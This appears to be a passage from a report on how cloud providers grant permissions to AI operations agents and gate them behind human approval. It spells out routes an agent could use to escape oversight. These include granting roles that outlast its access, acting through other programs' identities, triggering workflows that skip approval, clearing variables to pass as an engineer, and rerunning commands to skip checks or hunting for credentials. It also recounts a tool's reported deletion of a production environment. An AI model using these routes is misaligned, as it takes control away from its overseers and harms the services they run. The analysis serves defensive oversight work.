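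Takayama (2026), in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations*, tested the new feature within days by breaking a demonstration application in two ways. The first fault was a missing firewall rule that the application needed to reach its database. DevOps Agent produced a mitigation plan but could not carry it out, because AWS did not support the agent adding such a rule. The second fault stopped traffic from reaching a network gateway. The agent asked for approval, and after Takayama gave it, the agent added the missing route and the application recovered.

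Two trials on a demonstration application establish independently that the agent can change a live AWS account and that, in August 2026, it could recommend mitigations that it could not perform. They provide little evidence of how often the agent is right.

By December 2026, AWS was calling the product AWS Ops Agent. MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Unveils AI Agent Database Tools and Ops Agent at AWS re:Invent* reported that the new version was generally available, but that its special capabilities for networking and managing cloud costs were still in preview. According to AWS, customers define which actions the agent can take and approve them before they run. The agent checks that an action is safe before applying it, then checks that it resolved the incident.

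The published results need some caution. AWS announced in March 2026 that customers and partners had reported up to 75% less time to resolve incidents, investigations up to 80% faster, and 94% accuracy in finding causes. The first two figures describe the best cases, not typical ones. AWS has also published two accounts of a success at Zenchef, a restaurant software company. Both describe an incident during a company hackathon, an investigation of 20 to 30 minutes and a time saving of roughly 75%, and both quote the same manager. But the cause was a wrongly configured permission on a server in one account and a new release of a program that could not handle a value in the database in the other. Either at least one account of what the agent found is wrong, or AWS has merged two incidents.

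### Amazon's own teams

In a December 2025 talk, automatically transcribed in Kazuya's *AWS re:Invent 2025*, the agent's product manager said that Amazon and AWS teams had started using it in their on-call work in August, before the public launch. By December it had handled more than 1,000 live incidents, and Amazon put its success rate in finding the root cause at 86%. The developers had reviewed the incidents with the teams that responded to them.

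techpartner.news' *AWS unveils new 'frontier agents' focused on improving software development lifecycle* gives the volume as "thousands" of escalations, with an estimated rate of over 86%. The two counts may use different definitions of an incident. Both go back to Amazon.

These are the best figures Amazon has given for work close to its own infrastructure, because some of the incidents came from AWS service teams. But they measure only diagnosis, and do not show which services the incidents affected or whether the agent could change those services.

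The product manager argued that even an incorrect investigation saves time, because it explores dead ends that an engineer would otherwise have to explore. That is reasonable if an engineer reads the result. But at the reported rate of 86%, 1,000 incidents produce about 140 wrong or incomplete diagnoses. If another program acted on every diagnosis automatically, some of those would lead to wrong changes to production.

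Nine teams at Amazon Ads use DevOps Agent for investigations. According to AWS, they have begun experimenting with additional agents that take its diagnoses and mitigation plans and "propose and ship fixes autonomously". Amazon has not published results from that experiment or said what the agents are allowed to change.

Amazon Ads reports that 86% of tickets received an automated root cause analysis. This figure measures coverage, not accuracy, and matches the one from the earlier talk only by coincidence. Amazon Ads also reports that investigations took 58% less time and that the mean time to resolution fell by 33%. These data are from April and May 2026. Audible, Amazon's audiobook company, reports 84% accuracy and says that in 81% of cases the agent led to a faster resolution than people working alone.

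AWS lists both businesses as customers of the agent. They are part of Amazon, but an advertising service runs on the cloud, and fixing it would not by itself give an agent any authority over the systems that place other customers' virtual machines or control their access. Evidence about AWS's own service teams is more relevant to control of the provider, but there is less of it.

### Azure SRE Agent

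Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent, which can carry out fixes as well as suggest them, became generally available in March 2026, the same month as Amazon's agent. Microsoft's *execute mitigations* compares using the agent with making a fix manually, where an engineer opens the Azure portal, finds the affected resource and clicks through several pages to change it. With the agent, the engineer asks for the fix and approves it. The agent then makes the change, checks whether it worked and reports the result, and Azure's monitoring service keeps a record.

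The agent has read-only access when a customer first sets it up. Microsoft requires the customer to assign it roles with write permission before it can change anything. Its authority to make changes therefore comes from the customer and applies to the customer's resources.

In the Azure outage of February 2026, a customer's SRE Agent might have traced the virtual machine failures to a missing download, but it could not have restored access to Microsoft's storage accounts because no customer has permission to change them.

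An agent of the same design could do so if Microsoft gave it a suitable role on the company's internal systems. The product's documentation does not establish whether Azure's engineers have done this, for which services, or with what power to act, so any claim that the agent has authority over Microsoft's own infrastructure needs separate evidence.

### Writing and deploying changes

Besides responding to incidents, AI agents write, review and test changes before anyone deploys them. Google expects the number of changes to grow about fourfold. Papapanagiotou and colleagues use the fourfold figure as a target for developer productivity, as a target for the number of code changes and as a projected increase in the speed of development. Elsewhere they write of a four- to tenfold rise in code volume. None of these figures measures growth that has already happened.

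Even the lower figure would strain human review. If engineers spent the same total time reading four times as many changes, each change would get a quarter of the time. Papapanagiotou and colleagues expect that reviewers who tried to keep up would tire and approve almost anything. They want engineers to review designs, intentions and policies before an AI writes the code, and to leave more of the detailed checking to software and other agents.

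Google requires the agent that writes a piece of code to be isolated from the agent that defines its tests or reviews it. Otherwise a misunderstanding in the code could reappear in the test, and the test would pass. The requirement does not specify different underlying models, so two agents that both run on Gemini might still misunderstand an instruction in the same way.

More changes also leave less time to watch each one. Google normally releases software gradually and checks for problems before continuing. Papapanagiotou and colleagues argue that the usual waiting periods will become a bottleneck and that automated checks should assess the health of a release much faster. Faster checks would help with faults that show up quickly, but they would have done little to prevent Google's June 2025 outage, because the fault in the quota check behind it stayed hidden for two weeks.

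Rollbacks become harder too. If a faulty change goes into production at noon and another 40 follow before anyone notices, going back to the version from before noon also removes those 40 changes, one of which may have closed a security hole. Google proposes switching off only the faulty part where possible. Otherwise, an AI would write a small repair and deploy it on top of the later changes.

Papapanagiotou and colleagues say Google must adopt that second method, but do not claim that it is already in general use. It would go considerably further than the mitigations in the simulated outage. Engineers have seen the effects of restarting a program or moving traffic many times, but a newly written repair has never run before, and engineers are under pressure to deploy it quickly during an outage.

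AWS offers customers an agent that reviews changes before release. AWS says the agent tests a change in a separate environment and assesses the risk to code that depends on it. The agent can recommend blocking the deployment. Deriv, an online broker, says the agent reviews every proposed change across its engineering organisation and returns a verdict in minutes. Reviews used to take hours, and sometimes a full day. According to Deriv, one review found a missing database permission that would have caused a production failure with no visible error.

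Such a reviewer may have no permission to deploy anything, but it still affects what reaches production, especially if engineers come to accept its verdicts without checking them. The same is true of an agent that only writes configuration. In the simulated outage, Gemini wrote the repair, an engineer approved it, and conventional automation with much broader permissions applied it to the running service. A list of the agent's permissions would therefore understate its influence over production, which also depends on who reads its changes and how closely.

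## The permissions operations agents receive

An agent that only writes changes needs no permission to apply them, but one that applies them itself must send its instructions under an account, and the control plane accepts or refuses them according to that account's permissions. AWS tells customers to assume that an agent can do anything its permissions allow, because agents choose their tools as they work and their designers cannot list the steps in advance.

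### Four ways to give an agent access

Administrators can give the agent its own account, with only the permissions its job requires. They can then see in the logs which actions the agent took. AWS recommends a dedicated role for each agent. At the lowest grade on its scale of how well organisations manage agents, staff and agents share some roles, permissions are broad, and nobody has a way to revoke them.

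An agent can also inherit the permissions of the person who runs it. This takes almost no setup, but an engineer may hold broad production access for rare emergencies, and the agent then has that access during every routine job. Michael Scott, who heads security at Immuta, argues in Help Net Security's *Immuta CISO predicts critical AI incidents at major enterprises within 18 months* (2026) that agents should be trusted less than their users, because they can find ways of completing a task that nobody anticipated when granting the permissions. Immuta sells software for controlling access to data, so it has an interest in this conclusion. ITPro's *AI agents are gaining employee-level access* warns that an agent may keep its creator's permissions after that person has moved to another job.

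Delegated access can be much narrower. Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority* describes a design for an office assistant that helps an employee get access to a dashboard. When the employee confirms the request, the system records the agent, her account, the dashboard and the one permitted action, submitting a single request for viewing access. This authority works once, expires if unused, and gives the agent none of the employee's other permissions.

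With on-demand access, a system issues permissions when a task begins and withdraws them when the task ends. The agent may take many actions during that time, and it doesn't need to borrow a person's permissions. These arrangements can also be combined. For example, an agent can have its own account with almost no permanent permissions and receive more for each incident.

### Azure SRE Agent's permission flow

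Azure SRE Agent, the operations agent that Microsoft sells to customers, has its own account and can also act with a person's permissions. When a customer creates the agent, Azure creates a managed identity for it, which is an account for a program, with credentials that Azure manages. The customer then chooses which resource groups the agent will work on. A resource group is a named collection of resources, such as a website, its database and its storage.

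The customer also picks one of two permission levels, according to Microsoft's *Agent Permissions*. At the Reader level, the agent can view the resources and query their logs. The Privileged level also lets it modify the kinds of resource that Azure finds in the chosen groups.

Even a Reader-level agent can make some changes. Azure gives every agent the Monitoring Contributor role across the whole subscription so that it can acknowledge and close alerts, and the role also lets it change monitoring settings. The role does not let an agent restart or delete a machine, but an agent that wrongly closed an alert could delay engineers' response to a problem.

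If an engineer asks a Reader-level agent to add capacity to an application, the agent first tries the command under its own identity, and Azure denies it. The agent then reports the denial and asks for permission to rerun the command with a person's credentials, which Microsoft calls "on-behalf-of" access. The same happens when an alert or a schedule starts the agent's work.

Only people with the product's Administrator role can lend their permissions this way, and they must use a work or school account. The command still fails if the lender also lacks permission for the action. According to Microsoft, when a command succeeds, the agent reports whose permissions it used.

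The agent can keep the borrowed permissions for more than one command. Azure stores an encrypted token with the approval, and during what Microsoft calls a deep investigation, the agent reuses that token for every operation in the task, but not for other tasks. The permission request also includes a scope. Microsoft's example is management.azure.com, the address of Azure Resource Manager, which receives all of Azure's control-plane requests. A scope that wide does not restrict the token to one application. The agent's own software apparently restricts the token to a single command or task, so the restriction depends on that software working correctly.

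If the agent's own identity has enough permission, it does not borrow anyone else's. Depending on its settings, it either asks an Administrator to approve the action or goes ahead. When approval is required, the person who asks, the person who approves and the account that acts can all have different permissions. In an older worked example from Microsoft, a junior engineer asks the agent to repair a faulty connection setting. The engineer has permission to change the application directly but cannot approve the same change through the agent. An Administrator approves it, and the agent applies it under its own identity. The process does not require the Administrator to have permission over the application. In other cases the requester may lack that permission too, so approval can allow a change that neither person could have made directly.

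Withdrawing access is less precise than granting it. According to Microsoft's permissions page, customers cannot remove individual permissions from the agent. They can only remove whole resource groups, which revokes all the agent's access to those groups.

### Reader, Contributor and Owner

The agent works through Azure's command-line tool, az. Microsoft promises that "if you can run it in az, your agent can run it too", as long as the agent's identity has the permission. Regardless of its permissions, the agent never runs commands that delete or remove something, and it cannot use Azure's store of passwords and keys. It also checks for locks that customers have placed on resources to prevent changes.

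Microsoft's examples of commands that modify resources include restarting a web application, resizing a virtual machine and creating a role assignment. Creating a role assignment grants permissions, because it gives an account a role on some set of resources.

Azure has three general-purpose roles that show the difference. Suppose that a shop keeps its web application, virtual machine and database in one resource group, and that the agent's identity has one of these roles on that group and nothing else. Azure would then allow the following:

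| Request | Reader | Contributor | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| View the web application's properties | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Restart the web application | No | Yes | Yes |
| Resize the virtual machine | No | Yes | Yes |
| Give another account a role on this group | No | No | Yes |
| Give another account a role on the whole subscription | No | No | No |

A Contributor can do nearly everything to the shop that an Owner can. An agent with this role could keep the shop offline all day by restarting it repeatedly. Each restart requires the role, so the restarts would end as soon as an administrator removed it.

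Unlike permission to restart a service, permission to grant permissions lets an agent change who else can act, and those changes remain after the agent's own permission is removed. An agent with the Owner role, for example, could make another account an Owner. If an administrator then removed the agent's role, the second account would keep its own and could make a third account an Owner. To regain control of the group, the administrator would have to find every account that received permissions directly or indirectly from the agent.

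A new Owner would also avoid some of the product's protections. The block on deletion applies only to commands that Azure SRE Agent runs, so another program using the second account could delete the database. The block would also stop the agent from undoing the grant it made, because removing a role assignment is a deletion.

The shop's administrators would still have an advantage. An Owner of one resource group cannot remove roles that people hold over the whole subscription, so administrators with those roles could list the group's role assignments and remove any they did not recognise, if they knew to look. Cloud providers also offer ways to limit the power to grant permissions. Azure can restrict which roles an account may assign and to whom. In AWS, an administrator can set a permissions boundary, which limits what a role can do even if someone later attaches broader permissions to it.

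Neither of Microsoft's two permission levels includes the Owner role, so an agent with the standard setup could not assign roles unless a customer gave it a suitable role or lent it one. The loan is easier to overlook. If an Owner lends permissions for a single role assignment, the agent stops using them when the task ends, but the new role assignment remains in place.

An agent might attempt this without any hidden aim. The developer who describes the dashboard assistant in Biometric Update reports that, during a test, someone said the dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day. The assistant skipped the request form it was built to use and tried to change the permissions directly, although nobody had told it to. This is one anecdote from an unnamed company's test of an office assistant, and it doesn't establish how often operations agents do the same. But it shows why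 agents should not receive the right to assign roles by default along with their other permissions.

### Using a workload's identity

A Contributor may be able to change a program whose own identity has a more powerful role, so the separation between Contributor and Owner is often weaker than it appears in the table.

Suppose the shop's resource group also contains a deployment program that creates accounts for new applications and is an Owner of the whole subscription. A Contributor on the group cannot assign roles itself, but if it can change the program's code, it can add an instruction that assigns one. When the program runs, Azure accepts the instruction because the program's identity is an Owner, and it logs the deployment program as the account responsible.

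An agent that can alter a program may be able to use that program's roles, so an administrator's list of what the agent can reach has to include them. This access is limited if the program accepts only reviewed and signed code, or if its identity can only read one database. Without such a restriction, a Contributor role on a resource group lets the agent do whatever the most powerful identity among the group's programs can do.

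An operations agent is also a program with an identity, so people can use it in the same way. According to Microsoft, Administrators of Azure SRE Agent can edit its response plans, connect it to other systems and build custom agents within it. Azure offers the Administrator role to anyone who is an Owner or Contributor on the agent's own resource. Someone with no permissions on the shop's database might therefore be able to change it through the agent.

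This is most consequential at the provider, such as Microsoft or AWS, whose engineers maintain the software that checks roles. Customers cannot change that software because the provider operates it. An agent that could deploy unreviewed code to it could influence every permission check, whatever roles the agent formally had. The published accounts of AI Operator, AWS DevOps Agent and Azure SRE Agent do not describe any such access.

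### Roles and inheritance at AWS

A customer who sets up AWS DevOps Agent creates roles for it in Identity and Access Management (IAM), AWS's permissions system. A role is an identity that a person or program can take on to receive temporary credentials with the role's permissions. The user guide from AWS (2026) also describes managed policies, which are lists of permissions that AWS writes and maintains, and Agent Spaces, which AWS isolates from one another. A customer can therefore give the agent that handles the payment system different access from the one that handles the website.

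Many other agents on AWS use a developer's permissions. AWS operates servers that connect coding assistants to its services. An assistant connected this way works with the developer's existing permissions, so the customer does not have to build a second permissions model. AWS labels the assistant's requests, which lets a customer apply different rules to them. For example, a company could let a developer delete a storage volume but refuse the same request when it comes through the assistant.

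Matt Garman, the chief executive of AWS, wrote on 23 November 2026 that an agent working for an employee should inherit at most that employee's permissions. Observer reports that he expects many jobs to call for less. The rule prevents employees from using agents to get around their own restrictions, but how much it limits an agent depends on the employee's access. An agent working for someone in accounts could do little to the infrastructure, while one working for an engineer with administrator access to a production service could delete that service and still be within the limit. The rule does not cover agents that start work in response to an alert and are not working for a particular employee.

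A week later, at its annual conference, AWS announced IAM for Agents. inside-it.ch's *AWS will KI-Agenten von der Leine lassen* describes it as giving agents their own cryptographically verifiable identities, instead of having them use, for example, a human employee's permissions. ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind as AWS CEO Matt Garman outlines* (2026) adds that each sub-agent (an agent that another agent starts) will also have its own identity.

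AWS has released a preview of separate identities for AI agents. According to Biometric Update's *AWS, Seon and Authsignal introduce new tools to identify, authenticate AI agents*, these identities distinguish agents that share one IAM role. Administrators can refer to the identities in access rules and find them in CloudTrail, AWS's log of requests. AWS bases each identity on information from the service that runs the agent, so it does not rely on the agent to identify itself truthfully.

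An agent's identity mainly lets administrators write narrower rules and helps investigators work out afterwards which agent acted. It does not restrict anything until an administrator writes a rule that uses it.

The credentials are short-lived. *AWS 強化雲端資安 讓 AI Agent 擁有獨立身分憑證* (林, 2026) reports that one type lasts at most an hour, and the other lasts 12 hours unless an administrator shortens it to as little as one. This limits how long a thief could use a stolen copy, but the agent itself may keep access for longer because it can usually obtain a new credential when the old one expires.

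IAM Credential Broker, also in preview, gives agents access to outside systems, including Azure and Google Cloud, within the permissions of the user they work for. ITmedia's *アプリごとの「OAuth再実装」は不要に AWSが外部認証を統合する新機能「AWS IAM Credential Broker」が登場* reports that the agent receives only short-lived tokens, but that the broker renews them in the background after the user has consented once, so the agent keeps its access and can finish its task without asking again.

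The preview of agent identities supports agents that run on certain AWS services. Many coding agents run on an engineer's laptop instead, and AWS ordinarily receives only the engineer's credentials. Steele (2026), in *Agent attribution via Trusted Identity Propagation*, built a demonstration that identifies agents' actions in CloudTrail. Popular coding agents set identifying variables, such as a session number, when they start other programs. Software on the laptop reads these variables and requests credentials that record whether a person or an agent is acting.

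Steele notes that agents are generally not malicious and do not try to hide. Relying on this is reasonable when finding out which assistant created a forgotten storage bucket, but not when trying to detect a misaligned model. A model that can run commands on the laptop could clear the variables first and appear in the log as the engineer.

These are all products or recommendations for AWS customers. Amazon may apply the same practices to agents on its own infrastructure, but the announcements do not show that it does.

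### Google's ban on standing credentials

Under a rule Google has published for its own production systems, agents must not operate with their developers' standing, human-like credentials. Each agent must have an identity separate from any person's, and it may receive access only on demand, with the permissions it needs. Papapanagiotou and colleagues, who describe the rule, write that it is meant to protect reliability, because a single mistaken prompt could otherwise bring down Google's worldwide serving infrastructure.

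Separate identities also let Google reserve some actions for people. If an agent used an engineer's account, a system could not distinguish the agent's instructions from the engineer's. When the agent has its own identity, the system can reject its instructions and still accept the engineer's. For the same reason, Google wants a permanent record that links each autonomous action to one agent.

This is stricter than Garman's rule, which allows an agent to inherit all of an employee's permissions. But how much on-demand access restricts an agent depends on how long each grant lasts and who decides to issue it, and Papapanagiotou and colleagues specify neither. If software grants access automatically for every alert, a busy agent could have some access nearly all the time. For example, an agent that handles 50 alerts a day and keeps access for 30 minutes each time would accumulate 25 hours of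 access per day, or slightly more than one active grant at a time on average. This would still be better than permanent access to everything, because each grant could cover only the service with the problem.

The rule is also a requirement that Google has set itself, and there is no outside confirmation of how completely its agents meet it.

### Kiro and the AWS outage of December 2025

The best-known case of an agent damaging a hyperscaler's own service involves inherited permissions. In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that AWS had suffered a 13-hour interruption to a customer-facing system in mid-December, after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, make changes. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, a summary of that report, Kiro determined that it was best to "delete and recreate the environment".

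The Financial Times also reported that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer using them and gave the tools the same permissions. The engineers did not need a second person's approval, which such changes normally require. Several employees described another incident, which involved the tool Amazon Q Developer. A senior employee said both outages were small but "entirely foreseeable".

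Amazon published a reply the next day. It attributed the interruption to user error, specifically a misconfigured role, and argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. The event affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they are spending, in one of AWS's 39 regions. Amazon said no customers had contacted it about the interruption, and it called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false".

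The two accounts agree on more than Amazon's tone suggests. In December 2025, an AWS cost-management service stopped working for a time in one region, which AWS identified as one of its two in mainland China. An AI tool was involved, which Amazon called a coincidence but did not deny. The engineer had broader permissions than intended. AWS afterwards added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for production access.

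The duration is less certain. Amazon called the event "brief" but has not published a figure to compare with the 13 hours. Amazon also did not address in its reply whether Kiro chose to delete the environment. That detail comes from the newspaper's sources. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* notes that there were four, all unnamed, and that AWS's internal report never became public.

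Amazon's statements about a second incident are hard to reconcile. It first told the Financial Times that the incident had not affected a "customer facing AWS service", which seems to concede that something happened. The full statement AWS sent to The Decoder describes a single event but refers to safeguards introduced after "these events". Possibly an AI tool caused a problem in an internal system and Amazon does not count it as an event affecting AWS, but there is not enough public evidence to confirm this.

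The parties disagree most about the cause, and both could be right. AWS would have refused the deletion if the permissions had not been excessive, but if the newspaper's account is correct, those permissions did harm that day only because the tool decided to delete the environment. A person with the same role could have made the same mistake, as Amazon says, but an experienced engineer might have been much less likely to choose deletion as a repair. AWS advises assuming that an agent can do anything its permissions allow and warns that misconfigured permissions do damage at machine speed, which suggests that excessive access is more dangerous when an agent has it.

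Garman's maximum would not have prevented the incident, because Kiro reportedly had only the engineer's permissions. AWS might have prevented it by giving Kiro narrower access, which Garman expects many jobs to need. Google's rule would have kept the agent from using the engineer's standing credentials. Giving the agent its own identity would have helped only if its role excluded deletion. The same is true of on-demand access, since an agent can delete an environment in a few minutes. Delegated access for one action would have required the engineer to authorise this particular deletion. Azure SRE Agent's block on delete commands would have stopped the deletion, but it would also stop legitimate ones.

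The case shows that Amazon's engineers have let an AI tool change a production service of AWS itself, which Amazon's figures on diagnosis do not show. The authority involved was small, since Cost Explorer does not place virtual machines or check permissions. Neither account describes Kiro granting itself access or resisting the repair. An agent that picks a destructive fix and has permission to carry it out is enough to explain what happened.

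Amazon has not explained exactly what the new peer review covers. "Mandatory peer review for production access" could mean that a second engineer must approve someone's access, or that a second engineer must check each change. Under the first reading, an agent that inherits approved access could still delete an environment without anyone checking the command.

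## Where a human still has to approve

An approval gate is a point where a named human must approve an action before it runs. Approving someone's access to production does not count, because it does not cover the changes that person then makes.

### What makes an approval gate effective

Microsoft illustrates approval with an example from Azure SRE Agent. At 3:47 a.m., an alert reports high memory use in an application called prod-api. The agent finds that memory use has been climbing since 1:30 and has reached 94%, and that nobody has deployed a new version recently. It also finds in its stored notes that a restart resolved a similar incident in January. It recommends a restart and shows the engineer two buttons, Approve and Deny. The engineer approves, and memory use falls to 42%, which ends the incident.

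The engineer's approval adds protection only if the engineer would have noticed a bad recommendation, which requires information that does not come from the agent. Here the agent chose the measurements, summarised the deployments and picked the earlier incident, so an engineer who reads only its message can check little more than whether it makes sense. If the engineer also opened the memory graph for the past few months, they might find that the application needs a restart every few weeks, which would suggest a fault that another restart won't repair.

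Google's rules help a little with this. According to Papapanagiotou and colleagues, every system that agents use must offer a dry run, which predicts the effect of an action without carrying it out. The tool that would make the change generates the prediction, so the reviewer sees output that the model did not write.

The engineer needs time to check, knowledge of the application to understand the graph, and freedom to refuse. Pressing Deny at 3:47 means staying up to find another remedy while customers wait, so approving is nearly always easier. An employer can add to the pressure to approve, for example by judging engineers on how much they use AI. *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* (Bishop, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Amazon revised its guidelines for software engineers to emphasise results for customers over how much AI the engineers use.

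Finally, the agent must have no way to get the same result without approval. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes several cases, adapted from the company's log of its agents' misbehaviour, in which agents tried to get around an obstacle. One agent's deployment command failed a preliminary check, so the agent ran it again with an option that skips the check. Another agent lacked the access it needed and began searching through configuration files for other credentials. Anthropic attributes such actions to overeagerness, not hidden aims. An agent could also use either method to bypass an approval gate.

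### Google's autonomy levels

Papapanagiotou and colleagues grade Google's agents by which parts of incident response a human still performs:

| Level | Monitor | Investigate | Approve | Carry out the change | Resolve incidents that need several steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, manual | Software | Human | Human | Human | Human |
| L1, assisted | Software | Software | Human | Human | Human |
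| L2, partial autonomy | Software | Software | Human | Software | Human |
| L3, high autonomy | Software | Software | Software | Software | Human |
| L4, full autonomy | Software | Software | Software | Software | Software |

At L1, an engineer has to make the change personally, so they must at least work out what to type. At L2, they can approve the change with a click. At L3, the agent acts alone in well-defined situations, and people often receive a notification.

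AI Operator is at L2 for critical operations, where it needs approval, and at L3 for minor incidents. Google defines L4 partly by the ability to try a different mitigation when the first has failed. AI Operator does this when an alert does not clear, so it may already do part of what Google reserves for L4. Papapanagiotou and colleagues do not say whether a second attempt at a minor incident needs approval.

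Google sets conditions for moving an agent to each level. L1 requires little more than that engineers have and use tools that can investigate. For L2, engineers need confidence that the agent reliably proposes correct actions, and a safe way for it to carry them out. Google treats the step to L3 as critical because the agent will then change production without prior human approval. L3 requires high precision and strong safety controls, with more rigour where an unsupervised mistake would do more harm. For L4, the agent must also be able to manage a complex incident from start to finish.

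To be promoted beyond L2, an agent must show a sustained, statistically significant success rate on incidents whose correct answers human experts have verified. Google has not published the rate it requires, but a high one would take many incidents to establish. If an agent handles n independent incidents without a harmful mistake, we can be 95% confident that its rate of such mistakes is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 incidents without a harmful mistake. For a kind of incident that happens twice a week, that would take almost 29 years.

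This suits the work Google wants to automate first, such as local capacity shortages and familiar, short-lived faults, because common incidents provide the most evidence. The calculation also assumes that the agent will behave the same after promotion as before, which may not be true of a misaligned model.

Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe L2 as either a short stage for building trust or the result of a failed safety check. Google therefore expects to remove human approval eventually for many kinds of incident, and to bring it back when software detects something unusual. They argue that agents must change production themselves for Google to hold the cost of operations steady as development speeds up.

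### Review and Autonomous modes in Azure

Customers can run Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent in two main modes. In Review mode, the agent investigates, then waits for approval before it changes anything in Azure. Only people with the product's Administrator role can approve. In Autonomous mode, the agent makes the change immediately and reports what it did. Microsoft recommends Review for production incidents and security alerts, and Autonomous for test environments, daily health checks and cost reports.

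The defaults do not quite match these recommendations. A new agent starts in Review mode, but each incident response plan and scheduled task has its own mode, which overrides the agent's and is Autonomous unless the customer changes it. A customer who leaves the agent in Review mode but overlooks the setting in a production service's response plan could therefore have an agent that restarts the service without approval.

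Even in Autonomous mode, the agent has to ask before it uses a person's permissions. An agent with a narrow role therefore needs approval for actions its role doesn't cover. A customer who grants it a broader role to stop the interruptions also removes that approval step.

The Approve and Deny buttons cover only operations on Azure infrastructure. Even in Review mode, the agent can send emails, post to Teams (Microsoft's workplace chat service) and query outside data sources without approval. These actions can matter as much as a restart. For example, if the agent mistakenly announced that an incident was over, engineers might stop working on it. Microsoft offers separate automated controls for such actions.

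The agent can also start workflows on GitHub, a service where developers store code and run automated jobs. A workflow may have its own credentials for Azure. If the agent can start one without approval, it could cause a change to Azure that it would have needed approval to make directly. To prevent this, a customer would have to add an approval step to the workflow as well.

Microsoft advises customers to start in Review mode, watch the agent's recommendations for two to four weeks, and then switch to Autonomous mode for the situations in which they consistently approve. This is practical advice, but it treats approval as evidence that the agent was right. Engineers who approved without looking would have an equally consistent record. Google's comparison with expert-verified answers is a better basis for removing the approval requirement, because an approval alone does not count as a success.

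### Actions, plans and classes of action

An engineer can approve a single action or a whole plan with the same click. Before approving one action, such as restarting prod-api now, the engineer can look at the application's current state. But the engineer might instead approve a plan to restart it, add capacity if that fails, and then move traffic elsewhere. By the time the agent reaches the third step, conditions may have changed, and the destination may have no room for the extra traffic.

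Approving a class of actions means agreeing in advance to every case that fits a description, such as restarting any application in a group when its memory use passes 90%. Under an Autonomous response plan in Azure, for example, someone authorizes the agent once and nobody reviews the individual cases. A policy is even more general. Engineers might agree that no agent may take more than one cluster out of service at a time, and have software enforce the limit.

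Calling all of these "human approval" without saying which one applies would be misleading. Approving each action separately is not always the safest choice, because an engineer who sees the whole plan may notice that its steps make no sense together, even though each looks harmless alone. Google plans to have engineers review designs and policies for a related reason. It expects them to start rubber-stamping if they keep reading every line of code.

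An approved plan also has to limit what the agent does next. Anthropic examined mistakes made by the automated check it built for Claude Code, its coding agent. It reports that in most of them, the check correctly identified an action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" a proposed change has not agreed to let it overwrite the shared history of the code. People can make the same mistake when they decide whether an earlier approval covers a new request.

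### How carefully people review requests

The best measurements of approval come from Claude Code. It runs commands on a developer's computer and, in manual mode, asks before running a command or editing a file. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. An earlier Anthropic post reported 93%. However, users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents.

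A high approval rate alone does not prove that people are careless. If 97% of the requests are harmless, approving 97% is correct. Users may also reject a plan simply because they prefer another design. To measure how well people review requests, researchers have to know which ones should be refused.

In an Anthropic experiment, 1,053 paid professional testers worked on coding tasks in a prepared environment. Once in each session, Anthropic replaced the text of a request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

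Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89.0%. The testers caught only six of the 116 commands it missed, so in this experiment, adding a routine human review after the automated check would have raised the share blocked to only 89.6%.

These figures may not apply directly to a cloud provider. The testers were not working on their own projects, and a mistake could not hurt anyone they knew. An engineer responsible for a payment system might read more carefully, though perhaps not during an outage. Anthropic also used the results to justify a change to a product it sells, but it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

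*Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Fails* (Hembree, 2026) reports that Amazon's top security engineer similarly considers routine human approval broken because people are inconsistent.

Users also turn off approval requirements. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point switched off permission checks or told the agent not to ask again about a type of command. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reported that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without approvals about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

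In the same study, Anthropic interprets that change more favourably, suggesting that experienced users switch from approving every step to watching and intervening when something goes wrong. New users interrupted Claude Code in about 5% of its turns, and experienced users in about 9%. Watching and intervening can work well in coding because a developer can usually undo an edit. It works less well for an action that finishes in a second and is hard to reverse, such as deleting a volume or giving another account a role.

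A misaligned model might do better against reviewers than the planted commands did, because it could choose actions that look routine and write the explanation itself. But even weak review can hinder a plan that requires many suspicious requests. If reviewers catch 13.6% of them independently, the chance that they refuse at least one out of ten is 1 − 0.864¹⁰, or about 77%. At a 5% catch rate, it is about 40%. A refusal hinders the plan only if someone investigates why the agent made the request, since otherwise the agent can try something else. Reviewers also have only one chance to stop a plan that depends on a single request, such as one role assignment.

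### Approving 3,000 actions a day

Suppose a provider's agents propose 3,000 actions a day and engineers spend 30 seconds reviewing each. The reviews would take 25 person-hours a day, or slightly more than a full eight-hour shift for each of three people. A large provider could easily afford the staff.

But 30 seconds is only about long enough to read the message about prod-api, not to check it. With five minutes for each request, the engineers could open a graph or look through recent changes, but reviewing all the requests would take 250 hours and more than 31 people. The engineers would also have to know the services involved, so the provider could not assign the requests to whoever was free.

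Reviewers would tire early, since at 30 seconds per request each would get through 50 requests in 25 minutes. If 30 of the day's 3,000 actions were dangerous and the reviewers caught them at the same overall rate as Anthropic's testers, they would stop about four and approve 26. At the testers' rate after 50 requests, they would stop one or two.

These numbers are hypothetical, and no provider has published how many approvals its engineers give. Still, the numbers suggest that requiring approval for everything could satisfy an auditor while stopping few bad changes.

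### Amazon's retail outages of March 2026

Amazon's online shop had four serious outages in one week in early March 2026. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026), drawing on the Financial Times and CNBC, reports that one of them kept shoppers from checking out, seeing prices or opening their accounts for six hours. The outages are the best-documented case of a hyperscaler's parent company arguing about how much human review AI-assisted changes need, but they are not evidence about control of the cloud, because they affected the retail business and did not involve AWS.

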